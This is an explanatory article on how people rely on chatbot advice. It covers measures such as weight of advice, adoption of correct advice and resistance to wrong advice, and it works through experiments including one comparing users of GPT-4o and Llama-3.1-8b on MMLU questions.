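# How people's answers depend on the accuracy and fluency of a chatbot's advice

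## What counts as relying on a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a large body of text to predict how a passage continues and then train further to answer requests. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly users for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Most of those users' messages ask for information or practical guidance. Some of the replies are wrong, and a wrong reply can read as smoothly as a right one. Psychologists and computer scientists therefore study when people adopt a chatbot's answer and how much of the model's accuracy carries over to their own answers. They also study whether fluent wording sways people regardless of the answer's accuracy.

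Reliance on a chatbot is the behaviour of letting its answer determine one's own final answer. For example, a student, Ruth, is asked how the final price compares with the original when a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The options are (A) the same, (B) 4% lower, (C) 4% higher and (D) 20% lower. Ruth picks A, then asks a chatbot, which correctly replies B and adds that 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If she changes to B because of the reply, she has relied on the chatbot. If she keeps A, that is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring the chatbot's answer when it is right and one's own is wrong.

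In the reverse case, Ruth has worked out the correct answer, B, and the chatbot replies A, wrongly explaining that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. If she switches to A, she has overrelied, which means she has adopted the chatbot's answer when it is wrong. She would also have overrelied if she had started from D, another wrong answer, and moved to A, though her mark would be zero whether or not she switched.

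Trust is an attitude, the belief that the chatbot is dependable, and a person can hold it without acting on it. Ruth may think the chatbot is excellent but keep her own answer because she wants the practice. She may also copy the letter it chose despite thinking it unreliable, because she has no idea and two minutes left. Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Jones and colleagues write that people trusted an assistant a certain percentage of the time, but those percentages describe how often people sided with the assistant, which is reliance in the sense used here.

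### Measuring a change of answer

Psychologists used judge-advisor experiments to study advice long before chatbots existed. In these experiments, the participant (the judge) answers a question under uncertainty, receives advice, and answers again. This is called an answer-first design because the person commits to an answer before consulting anyone. Researchers often pay for accurate final answers to give participants a reason to use good advice. In the alternative, a direct-to-AI design, people may open the chatbot at once. This is closer to how most people use chatbots, but it leaves no record of what each person would have answered alone.

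For numerical answers the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the person's actual weight. The weight a participant gives the advice is the fraction of the distance from their first estimate to the advice that they move. Someone who starts at 143 pounds and ends at 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.45. A weight of zero means that they ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it completely.

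The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a person who goes from 162 to 165 on advice of 163 has a weight of 3. Logg and colleagues set values above one to one and values below zero to zero. An average can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.45 could come from a group in which everybody moves a bit less than halfway toward the advice, or from one in which 45% adopt the advice outright and the rest ignore it. In the photograph experiment, participants differed a great deal, with a standard deviation of 0.35 or 0.37 depending on which source the researchers named.

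Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average their own estimate with the adviser's, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice, which makes them less accurate. So the usual finding, from well before studies of AI advice, is that people take too little advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports a similar result from Joshua Zonca and colleagues, whose 89 participants across two experiments made less use of seven "artificial advisers" than they could have.

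On a multiple-choice question, Ruth cannot move 45% of the way from A to B, so researchers can use a switch rate instead. This is the share of questions on which a person ends up with the advised answer, out of those on which their first answer differed from the advice. If Ruth answers 100 questions, differs from the chatbot on 40 of them and moves to its answer on 18, her switch rate is 18/40, or 45%. The calculation leaves out the 60 questions on which they already agreed, because she had nothing to switch to. The switch rate also misses smaller changes in what a person believes. Jones and colleagues had participants rate their confidence from 0% to 100% along with each answer, which also recorded when a person kept an answer but came to doubt it.

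A switch rate of 45% could consist entirely of corrections or entirely of mistakes. Two finer measures, adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice, separate these cases by accounting for whether the advice was right.

### Why agreement is not enough

Counting how often people's final answers match the chatbot's, without recording their first answers, can overstate reliance, because the two would often match even if they never communicated. Suppose a person alone gets 60% of four-option questions right, a model alone gets 80%, and their errors are independent and fall evenly on the three wrong options. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of questions, and they pick the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 2.7%. They therefore agree on nearly 51% of questions without any reliance. The figure is higher if both do better on the easier questions, as one would expect.

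Asking for a first answer before showing the advice solves most of this problem, because researchers can see who changed their answers. But people sometimes correct themselves on a second look, and someone who does so just after reading a chatbot's reply will appear to have followed it. A comparison group that answers twice without advice shows how many changes would have happened anyway. A direct-to-AI design has no first answer, so the comparison group has to be people who answer the same questions without a chatbot. This comparison can show reliance only for the group, since nobody knows what any one user would have picked alone.

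### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of the older research asked whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Participants became especially averse to the algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

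Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper never claimed that people avoid algorithms in general, though other researchers came to cite it as proof of this. Participants in its control conditions, who had not seen the algorithm err, chose the algorithm more often than a human's judgment. Schultze and Darrah, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, likewise tie aversion to having seen the algorithm perform before deciding.

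In their experiments, Logg and colleagues held the advice fixed and changed only the label. The 163 pounds in the photograph task was the average guess of 415 earlier participants. The researchers told half the sample that it was an average of people's estimates and the other half that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true. The average weight of advice was 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithm label. Confidence also rose more under the algorithm label, by nearly 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4.5 under the human label. Logg and colleagues called the effect algorithm appreciation and found it again when people forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. Fellow researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

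The effect weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between two outside advisers. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

In the photograph experiment, even participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it less than half the weight, though they underused it somewhat less than the others did. The advice was almost exactly right and pooled hundreds of guesses, so it deserved well over half. The experiment therefore does not support the later writers who sometimes describe algorithm appreciation as excessive trust. The 2015 and 2019 results do not contradict each other, because the first concerns choosing a forecaster after seeing it fail and the second concerns how far people move towards a single piece of advice from a source with no track record.

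### What a chatbot adds to a bare number

In these experiments the advice was a number or a choice, and everyone in a condition got the same advice. A chatbot's advice depends partly on how the user words the question. Ruth might paste in the whole problem or type only "is 20% up then 20% down the same". She might also leave out the options or reveal which answer she favours. Two people who ask the same model about the same problem can therefore get different advice, even before either decides whether to rely on it.

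A chatbot's reply also comes with reasons, and the user can argue back. Reasons can help, since anyone who sees 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 can check it. They can also persuade someone of a wrong answer, as the claim that a 20% rise and a 20% cut cancel out might. Jones and colleagues note that open conversation gives people more evidence about an adviser's competence, but also gives the adviser more room for rhetoric and appeals to authority. Their experiments kept the judge-advisor order but replaced the bare advice with a text conversation of up to five minutes. In one experiment, these conversations influenced people substantially more than a static hint, a single line stating which option was correct. However, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for an assigned option, and an ordinary assistant may argue less forcefully.

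The older research is thus only a guide to chatbots. Its measures of reliance apply to them well enough, but people may rely on chatbots more or less than those studies found.

### Preferring a human and following the machine

People who distrust AI may still rely on its advice. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested this with money at stake. *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian-language news report (Antipov, 2026), describes their three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then looked at investment options and made a provisional decision. Next they saw a recommendation, randomly assigned to come from a human or an AI, and could revise the amount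 they had put in. In all three experiments, people took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's. One experiment also examined trust, and found that participants who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser but were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations.

An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), reports two experiments of this kind, which may overlap with the three in the journal. In one, 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game, and in the other, 578 people played 26. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (strong preference for a human), the average was 56.78, a slight preference for humans. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between the two sources. However, people with strong preferences gave more weight to advice from the adviser they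 preferred. Mild distaste for AI therefore seems to do little to reduce its influence, though a firm preference for humans may reduce it somewhat.

Musso and Kappes offer a plausible account of why someone can prefer a human adviser and still follow an AI's suggestion. People compare advisers when they form a preference, but they judge the recommendation on the screen when they decide whether to take it. The results in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) are consistent with this. Across three experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, yet most picked the professional when they could choose their adviser freely.

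It is less clear whether people generally follow human or AI advice more. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, a pooling of many studies, that found a strong "human superiority effect". The equal reliance on human and AI advice in the City St George's experiments may therefore be particular to investment games. The gap between attitude and behaviour is better supported, and it means that a survey of trust cannot replace measuring reliance. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's investment advice was accurate or profitable, so it is unknown whether the people who followed it overrelied on it.

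### GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8b and MMLU

Researchers need questions with known answers to tell good reliance from bad. A common source is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020 to test models alone. It has nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, each with four options, one of them marked as correct. People can also answer these questions, with or without a chatbot.

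One experiment on how much of a model's accuracy carries over to its users' answers did this with two models of very different strength, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and offered it through ChatGPT. Meta released Llama-3.1-8b two months later as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and run it. The "8b" stands for eight billion weights, which was small even for the time. Newer models are more capable than both.

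The models' age affects how often switching to their answers helps, because newer models tend to be more accurate. In the earlier example, the person is right 60% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When their answers differ, the model is right in about 65% of cases, the person in 24%, and neither in the rest. If the model is right 95% of the time instead, it is right in about 90% of the disagreements. The same habit of giving way to the model therefore makes a user lose far fewer correct answers when the model is strong.

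## How to measure good and bad reliance

To find out whether switching to a chatbot's answer helped, a researcher has to know whether the person's first answer and the chatbot's advice were right. Each can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. Relying on the advice matters most when exactly one of the two is right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined a rate for each of these situations. Adoption of correct advice (r) is the rate at which the person switched to the right answer when they were wrong and the advice was right. Resistance to wrong advice (s) is the rate at which the person kept their answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. The literature calls r "relative AI reliance" (RAIR) and s "relative self-reliance" (RSR). Suppose that on a long test Ruth is wrong and the chatbot right 40 times, and she switches to its answer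 30 times. Her r is 30/40, or 0.75. If she is right and the chatbot wrong 20 times, and she keeps her answer 13 times, her s is 13/20, or 0.65.

Like the switch rate, both rates leave out cases in which the person and the adviser agree. Schemmer and colleagues used a task with only two options, so a person and an adviser who were both wrong had always given the same answer. On a four-option question they can give different wrong answers, and neither r nor s includes switches from one wrong option to another. The share of right answers that people give up, 1 − s, therefore measures only the overreliance that lowers their score.

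Researchers have not settled on these two rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten reported r and nine reported s. An older approach, just as common, counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person would have given that answer anyway. So two studies that report "overreliance" may have counted different things.

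The rates are informative only when read together. Someone who always switches has an r of 1 and an s of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. To see whether people can tell good advice from bad, one can compare r, how often they switch when they should, with 1 − s, how often they switch when they should not.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was normally right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants who saw the verdict without an explanation gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time (r) and kept a right answer despite wrong advice 71.9% of the time (s). Schemmer and colleagues took the high s as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants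 mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for right advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates discrimination ability, which is how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice, from response bias, which is their general reluctance to take any advice. The people judging hotel reviews were quite reluctant to take advice and very poor at telling whether it was correct.

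### Why a high follow rate can be good or bad

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that people who follow an AI's advice equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose a task has two options, the AI is right on seven questions out of ten, and a person follows it on seven. The person's accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. If they follow the seven right recommendations and reject the three wrong ones, all ten final answers are right. If they reject three right recommendations and accept all three wrong ones, only four are. Someone who follows 70% of the advice at random would get 58% right on average.

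People can also reach the same accuracy with different levels of reliance. With the same AI, someone could score 70% by following all of its advice or only 40% of it. Two versions of a chatbot could therefore leave users equally accurate even if one makes people follow its advice more often than the other does.

These ranges hold only for questions with two options, where rejecting the wrong option leaves the right one. On a four-option question, three options remain, so Ruth can reject bad advice and still be wrong.

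### From the two rates to accuracy

With r and s one can calculate how much of a model's accuracy should reach its users. Let u be user-alone accuracy and p the accuracy of the advice. For the simplest calculation, assume that:

- the errors are independent, so the advice is as accurate on the questions the person gets wrong as on those the person gets right;
- a person who is right and receives right advice keeps the answer;
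- when both are wrong, the final answer is wrong too.

The table gives the share of questions in each case and the share of those that end up answered correctly. The last two columns show these shares for a hypothetical user with u = 0.55, r = 0.75 and s = 0.65, who consults a model that is right either 85% or 60% of the time.

| First answer | Advice | Share of questions | Share of these that end right | Right per 100, 85% model | Right per 100, 60% model |
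|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | u p | 1 | 46.75 | 33.00 |
| wrong | right | (1 − u) p | r | 28.69 | 20.25 |
| right | wrong | u (1 − p) | s | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − u)(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all | | 1 | | 80.80 | 67.55 |

Adding up the rows gives

user-AI accuracy = u p + (1 − u) p r + u (1 − p) s

The user scores about 81% with the strong model and 68% with the weak one. That gap is only about 13 points, although the models' own scores are 25 points apart.

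Collecting the terms that contain p shows where the other 12 points went:

user-AI accuracy = u s + p [u (1 − s) + (1 − u) r]

This is a straight line in p. Its slope, the term in brackets, is the number of points users gain for each point the model gains. Suppose a better model replaces one piece of wrong advice with right advice. If the user already had the right answer, their chance of ending up right rises from s to 1, a gain of 1 − s. If the user was wrong, it rises from 0 to r. Weighting these gains by how often each case occurs gives 0.55 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.53. Users therefore gain 53% of any difference in accuracy between models, so a 25-point difference gives them 13.25 points.

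The same user has the same r and s with both models, but on questions where only the user or only the model is right, the user switches 68% of the time with the strong model and 57% with the weak one. The rates differ because the strong model is right on more of these questions. A researcher who had only the switch rates might conclude that the user was warier of the weak model.

The hotel-review experiment offers a rough check of the formula. Participants who saw no explanations were right 55.5% of the time on their own, and half of the advice was right. With their r and s, the formula gives 54.3%, and they scored 53.9%. The formula was less accurate for the group that also saw explanations, giving 54.6% when the actual score was 56.3%.

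### What a smaller gap can mean

The narrowing of the gap from 25 points to 13 does not show whether users exercised good judgement by catching many of the weak model's mistakes. Three extreme users illustrate why.

A user who defers completely (r = 1, s = 0) scores the same as the model, so the gap between the strong and weak models stays at 25 points. A user who ignores all advice (r = 0, s = 1) scores 55% with either model, so there is no gap. A user with perfect discrimination (r = 1, s = 1) takes all the right advice and none of the wrong, and scores 93% with the strong model and 82% with the weak one. This gap is about 11 points because a better model can only help on the 45% of questions that the user would get wrong without advice.

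Perfect judgement shrinks the gap, and stubbornness shrinks it further. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad can produce the same gap as one with perfect judgement. If this user switches 45% of the time whether the advice is good or bad, r is 0.45 and s is 0.55. The slope is again 0.45 and the gap again about 11 points, but the user scores only 69% and 57%. So if GPT-4o's users and Llama-3.1-8b's users end up closer together in accuracy than the two models, that alone does not show that anyone judged the advice well. Showing that also requires the users' scores, and ideally r and s.

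The formula also shows when judging the advice works better than copying every answer. The user in the table scores more than seven points above the weak model's 60% but four points below the strong model's 85%. This user would break even with a model that is right about 76% of the time. With a more accurate model, the user would do better to copy every answer.

### Where the formula breaks down

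The least realistic assumption is that the user's and the model's errors are independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose the 85% model is right on 95% of the questions the user would get right alone but on only 73% of those the user would get wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, but the user's score drops from 81% to 79% because the model is now less accurate on the questions where the user needs help.

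More generally, suppose that correlation raises the share of questions that both get right by d, while u and p stay fixed. The share that both get wrong then also rises by d, and user-AI accuracy changes by d (1 − r − s). Users who distinguish right advice from wrong better than chance have an r + s above 1, so correlation lowers their accuracy. Correlation has no effect on users who switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, because their r + s is 1. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result for an ideal decision-maker, who gains less from the AI's information the more it overlaps with their own.

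The formula overestimates final accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when applied to data from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer, giving 736 pairs of answers. The model was wrong in 48 of the 521 cases where the physician had started out right (9%) and in 44 of the 215 where the physician had started out wrong (20%), so the model's errors were clearly correlated with the physicians'. With the physicians' r and s, both about 64%, the formula predicts a final accuracy of 84.1%. Using the actual number of cases in each row of the table lowers the prediction to 83.4%. The physicians' actual final accuracy was 82.6%.

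The rest of the shortfall comes from six cases in which a physician had the right answer, saw the model give the same answer, and changed to a wrong one. In the 44 cases where the physician and the model were both wrong at first, no final answer was right. The other two assumptions therefore held almost perfectly in this experiment, and all the violations together made the formula wrong by only 1.5 points.

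A bigger problem, at least for comparing models, is that r and s may depend on the model. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI and too little on less skilled AI. If users of the weak model grow suspicious, r might fall from 0.75 to 0.60 and s rise from 0.65 to 0.80. Their score barely changes, from 67.6% to 66.8%, because they lose about as much by rejecting right advice as they gain by rejecting wrong advice. But if the weak model's mistakes are more convincing than the strong model's, and s falls to 0.50 while r stays at 0.75, the score drops to 64% and the gap widens to nearly 17 points. A straight line drawn with one pair of rates would not show either change.

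A model can also make its advice easier to judge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calculates how well a person and a model would do together if the person weighed the model's stated confidence against their own. The joint score can be higher when the model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This advantage disappears if the person should always defer, because the joint score then equals the model's accuracy. In the formula, users of two models with the same p can have different values of r and s.

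The p in the formula is the accuracy of the advice people receive. This may be lower than the model's score on the full text of the same questions, because users may word their questions badly. If Ruth leaves out the options, for example, the chatbot may answer "no, it is not the same" without telling her which one to pick. Suppose a model gets 85% when it sees the whole question but only 70% on what users type. The formula then predicts that users will score 73%. A researcher who used 85% for p would expect 81% and might blame the missing eight points on poor judgement, when the cause was how users worded their questions. Misreading a question can also lead a person both to answer it wrongly and to describe it wrongly to the chatbot, which makes their errors more correlated with the chatbot's.

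To calculate r and s for a conversation, someone has to read the replies and decide which option, if any, the chatbot recommended. This is harder when the chatbot's answer changes over several rounds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, argue that one often cannot trace an error in the final result to a particular round. They planted false information in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people scrolled, copied and edited, and whether the false information reached their final work. Such records can show how people came to accept a mistake, but they do not provide the missing p.

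### The best score from choosing between two answers

A person who always picks the right answer when at least one of the two is right goes wrong only when both are wrong. With independent errors, the score is

1 − (1 − u)(1 − p)

which is the 93% that the perfectly discriminating user reached with the 85% model. Correlation lowers this limit, because it makes shared mistakes more common. The physicians and their model were both wrong in 44 of 736 cases, so perfect choices would have given 94.0%. Had the errors been independent, the limit would have been 96.3%.

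*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves that people who only choose between their own answer and the AI's can never achieve complementarity, however well they choose. The theorem measures complementarity by comparing the final answer with the better of the two on each separate case, and a choice between two answers cannot beat the better one. Over a whole test, good choices can still beat both the person's total and the model's, because the person is right on some questions and the model on others.

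People can exceed the limit only by reaching the right answer when both they and the chatbot were initially wrong. Ruth might have picked A and the chatbot D, but a step in the chatbot's working could lead her to B, the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration rather than reliance. The physicians had 44 chances to do this and never did, though a longer conversation may give people more to work with than a single reply does.

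### Relying too much or choosing badly

The perfect-choice limit is a hard standard to meet because it is based on the correct answers, which people don't have when they decide whether to accept advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that a definition of appropriate reliance must account for what the person could know at the time. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time on some kind of question and people can't tell which answers are wrong, it may be sensible to accept its answers, including the wrong ones.

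*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure. It starts from a contradiction in how researchers interpret results. When people with AI advice score better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers examined the mistakes people made in such experiments, they often found that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

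What Guo and colleagues call the reliance level is the switch rate. They compare the person with an ideal chooser who sees the same question and the same two answers, knows how often each source is right in such a situation, and picks the better bet. This gives four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's.
- The benchmark is what the ideal chooser scores.
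- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal chooser would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last is the real person's own score.

The reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, or the points people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus their real score, or the points they lose by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most that good judgement could add.

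In an invented example, Ruth and a chatbot disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. On 60 history questions, the chatbot is right 90% of the time and Ruth 10%. On 40 puzzles, Ruth is right 70% of the time and the chatbot 30%. If Ruth always followed the chatbot, she would get 66 right, which is the baseline. The ideal chooser would follow it only on history and get 82. Ruth follows it on 55 history questions and 15 puzzles, and gets 72.

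Ruth followed the chatbot 70 times, while the ideal chooser followed it 60 times. The best possible score for someone who follows it 70 times is 78, reached by taking its answer on all the history questions and ten puzzles. Ruth's ten-point shortfall therefore consists of four points of reliance loss and six of discrimination loss, or 0.25 and 0.375 of the 16 points that judgement could have added. Even the ideal chooser gets 18 questions wrong, although one of the two answers was right every time.

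Under this definition, overreliance means following the AI more often than the ideal chooser would. Accepting a particular wrong answer does not by itself count as overreliance, because the ideal chooser also accepts some wrong answers, including six on the history questions.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved people's scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal chooser would have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, meaning that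 people accepted the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so persuading them to follow it less often would have gained them almost nothing.

In a second experiment on judging hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal chooser scored only marginally above the baseline. Such an experiment can hardly test whether people combine their own judgement with an AI's, because they would gain almost nothing by doing so.

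The method's weak point is its benchmark. If every question is different, nobody knows the true odds that the AI is right on a given one. Guo and colleagues mainly used the observed results as those odds, which gives the ideal chooser some hindsight and makes the benchmark too high. They also grouped similar questions, which makes the benchmark too low, and their conclusions held. Because the method needs people's first answers, it can't be used in direct-to-AI experiments.

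## How much of a model's accuracy reaches its users

In the *ChatBench* experiment mentioned earlier (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered MMLU questions alone and with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and the models also answered the same questions alone. Because user-alone, user-AI and AI-alone accuracy all cover the same questions, the results show how much of the accuracy gap between the stronger and weaker model remains when people use them.

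### How the experiment worked

Of the 396 questions, 228 were in mathematics (95 elementary, 95 high-school and 38 college), 84 in conceptual physics and 84 on moral scenarios. A moral-scenarios question describes two short situations and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. Some MMLU questions have errors, so Chang and colleagues kept only questions that had passed an earlier manual check. They also manually reviewed every question that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, got wrong.

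The main study included 650 people, all fluent English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They received $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus ten cents for each correct answer. Each person worked on one subject. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to GPT-4o or Llama and, separately, to an answer-first or a direct-to-AI design.

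All participants first answered three questions alone. They then answered nine more with their model's help, labeled only "AI Chatbot" on screen. In the answer-first design, they tried each of the nine alone before using the chatbot. Chang and colleagues used both designs because they suspected that working on a question first might change how people used the chatbot. Participants had to send between one and 20 messages per question, but nobody told them what to write.

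To measure AI-alone accuracy, the researchers sent each model the full question with its four options and no further instructions. GPT-4o then extracted the chosen option, if there was one, from the reply. The researchers repeated this free-text test 50 times per question because a model's replies vary. They also ran letter-only tests, on which both models did much worse in mathematics, but a free-text reply is closer to what a user would see.

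### The gap between the models shrinks

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The averages weight the five subjects equally.

| Subject | Model | User alone | User-AI, direct-to-AI | User-AI, answer-first | AI alone, free-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 92 | 90 | 99 |
| | Llama | 81 | 86 | 90 | 88 |
| High-school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 70 | 73 | 85 |
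| | Llama | 45 | 62 | 64 | 64 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 52 | 52 | 73 |
| | Llama | 40 | 46 | 48 | 41 |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 84 | 84 | 97 |
| | Llama | 46 | 67 | 73 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 79 | 78 | 72 |
| | Llama | 79 | 72 | 74 | 49 |
| Average | GPT-4o | 55 | 75 | 75 | 85 |
| | Llama | 58 | 67 | 70 | 61 |

GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 25 percentage points on average. Between their users, the gap was 9 points in the direct-to-AI design and 5 in the answer-first design. (The rounded figures in the table give 24, 9 and 6.)

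The gap between the two groups of users was smaller than the gap between the models because GPT-4o's users scored about 10 points below GPT-4o, while Llama's users scored 6 to 9 points above Llama. Much of the Llama group's advantage over the model came from moral scenarios, where Llama got only 49% and its users 72–74%. The chatbot contributed little to those scores, since people in the Llama group scored 79% on such questions alone. In maths and physics, GPT-4o's users scored 14 points below their model and Llama's users only 2 to 5 points above theirs, but the gap between the two groups of users was still about 9 and 6 points. The gap in these subjects shrank mainly because GPT-4o's users did not get the full benefit of its accuracy.

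GPT-4o's users scored significantly below the model in every subject except moral scenarios, while the scores of Llama's users differed significantly from the model's only in moral scenarios.

The gap looked somewhat smaller than it was because the people assigned to Llama happened to be slightly better at the questions. They scored 58% alone, against 55% for the GPT-4o group, and 40% against 28% in college maths. Comparing each group's gain over its own solo score adjusts for this. GPT-4o's users gained about 20 points in both designs, while Llama's users gained 8 in direct-to-AI and 12 in answer-first, so the gaps become 12 and 9 points. This overcorrects, because a chatbot would have helped a weaker group with some questions that a stronger group could answer unaided. The real gap is probably between the unadjusted and adjusted figures, both of which are well below 25 points.

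The difference between the two designs may also be due to chance. Each of the gaps between users has a margin of error of five or six points either way, calculated by combining the standard errors that Chang and colleagues report. GPT-4o's users averaged 75% in both designs, and Llama's users did only slightly better when they had answered first. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that answering first changes people's final accuracy, although it may change how they talk to the chatbot.

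### Which questions users get right

A model and its users can have similar average accuracy even if they succeed on different questions, so Chang and colleagues compared AI-alone and user-AI accuracy question by question. The correlation was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI design and 0.46 in the answer-first design, which means AI-alone accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in users' accuracy across questions.

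Noise could explain some of this weak correlation, because users gave far fewer answers to each question than the models did. To check, the researchers simulated users who had exactly the model's chance of success on each question and gave as many answers as the real users had. The simulated correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, so noise explains little of the weakness.

AI-alone accuracy was even worse at predicting how much the chatbot improved people's answers to a question, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27. Adding user-alone accuracy, which reflects how hard people found the question, improved predictions of user-AI accuracy. A formula combining the two measures had a correlation with user-AI accuracy of 0.63 in the direct-to-AI design and 0.55 in the answer-first design, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

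GPT-4o's users did worse than the model on 57% of questions and better on 15%. Llama's users did worse than the model on 39% and better on 44%. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because users cannot do better than GPT-4o on questions it always gets right.

### Where the accuracy gets lost

Users can lose the benefit of a model's accuracy in the conversation, by wording the question so that the chatbot gives a worse answer than it would give to the full text. This lowers the accuracy of the advice, p in the formula for joint accuracy. They can also lose it in the decision, by not adopting a right answer from the chatbot. Only this second loss involves reliance.

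Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify every conversation. They counted a conversation as mirroring the benchmark if the user's first real message was a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the model replied with an answer, and the user submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations followed this pattern, which is the kind of exchange a benchmark score measures. People can also reach the right answer after asking in their own words or arguing with the chatbot, so the other 66% were not all failures.

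To see where things went wrong, the researchers picked out conversations in which a user got a question wrong that the same model had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o had more than 300 such conversations. It gave the user the right answer in 36% of them, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Llama had only 116, because it answered fewer questions correctly in all 50 attempts. It gave the right answer in 23% of them, no clear answer in 34% and a wrong answer in 43%.

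So in most of these failures, the user never received the right answer. Questions that GPT-4o never missed when given the full text also accounted for roughly half of the wrong answers from people using it. The 650 participants answered nine questions each. About 2,900 of those answers came from people using GPT-4o, and a little over 600 of these were wrong.

A typical problem was that the user asked a related but different question, often leaving out information needed to answer the original one. In one question from the experiment, a number rounded to the nearest hundred gives 500, and the user has to choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. A user who types only "what numbers round to 500" might correctly be told that they run from 450 to 549, but still has to apply this to the options, which the chatbot has not seen. If the user then picks 547, the mistake is their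 own, but the case would probably be classified as the chatbot giving no clear answer. The 43% may therefore include cases where the chatbot was helpful and the user misapplied its reply.

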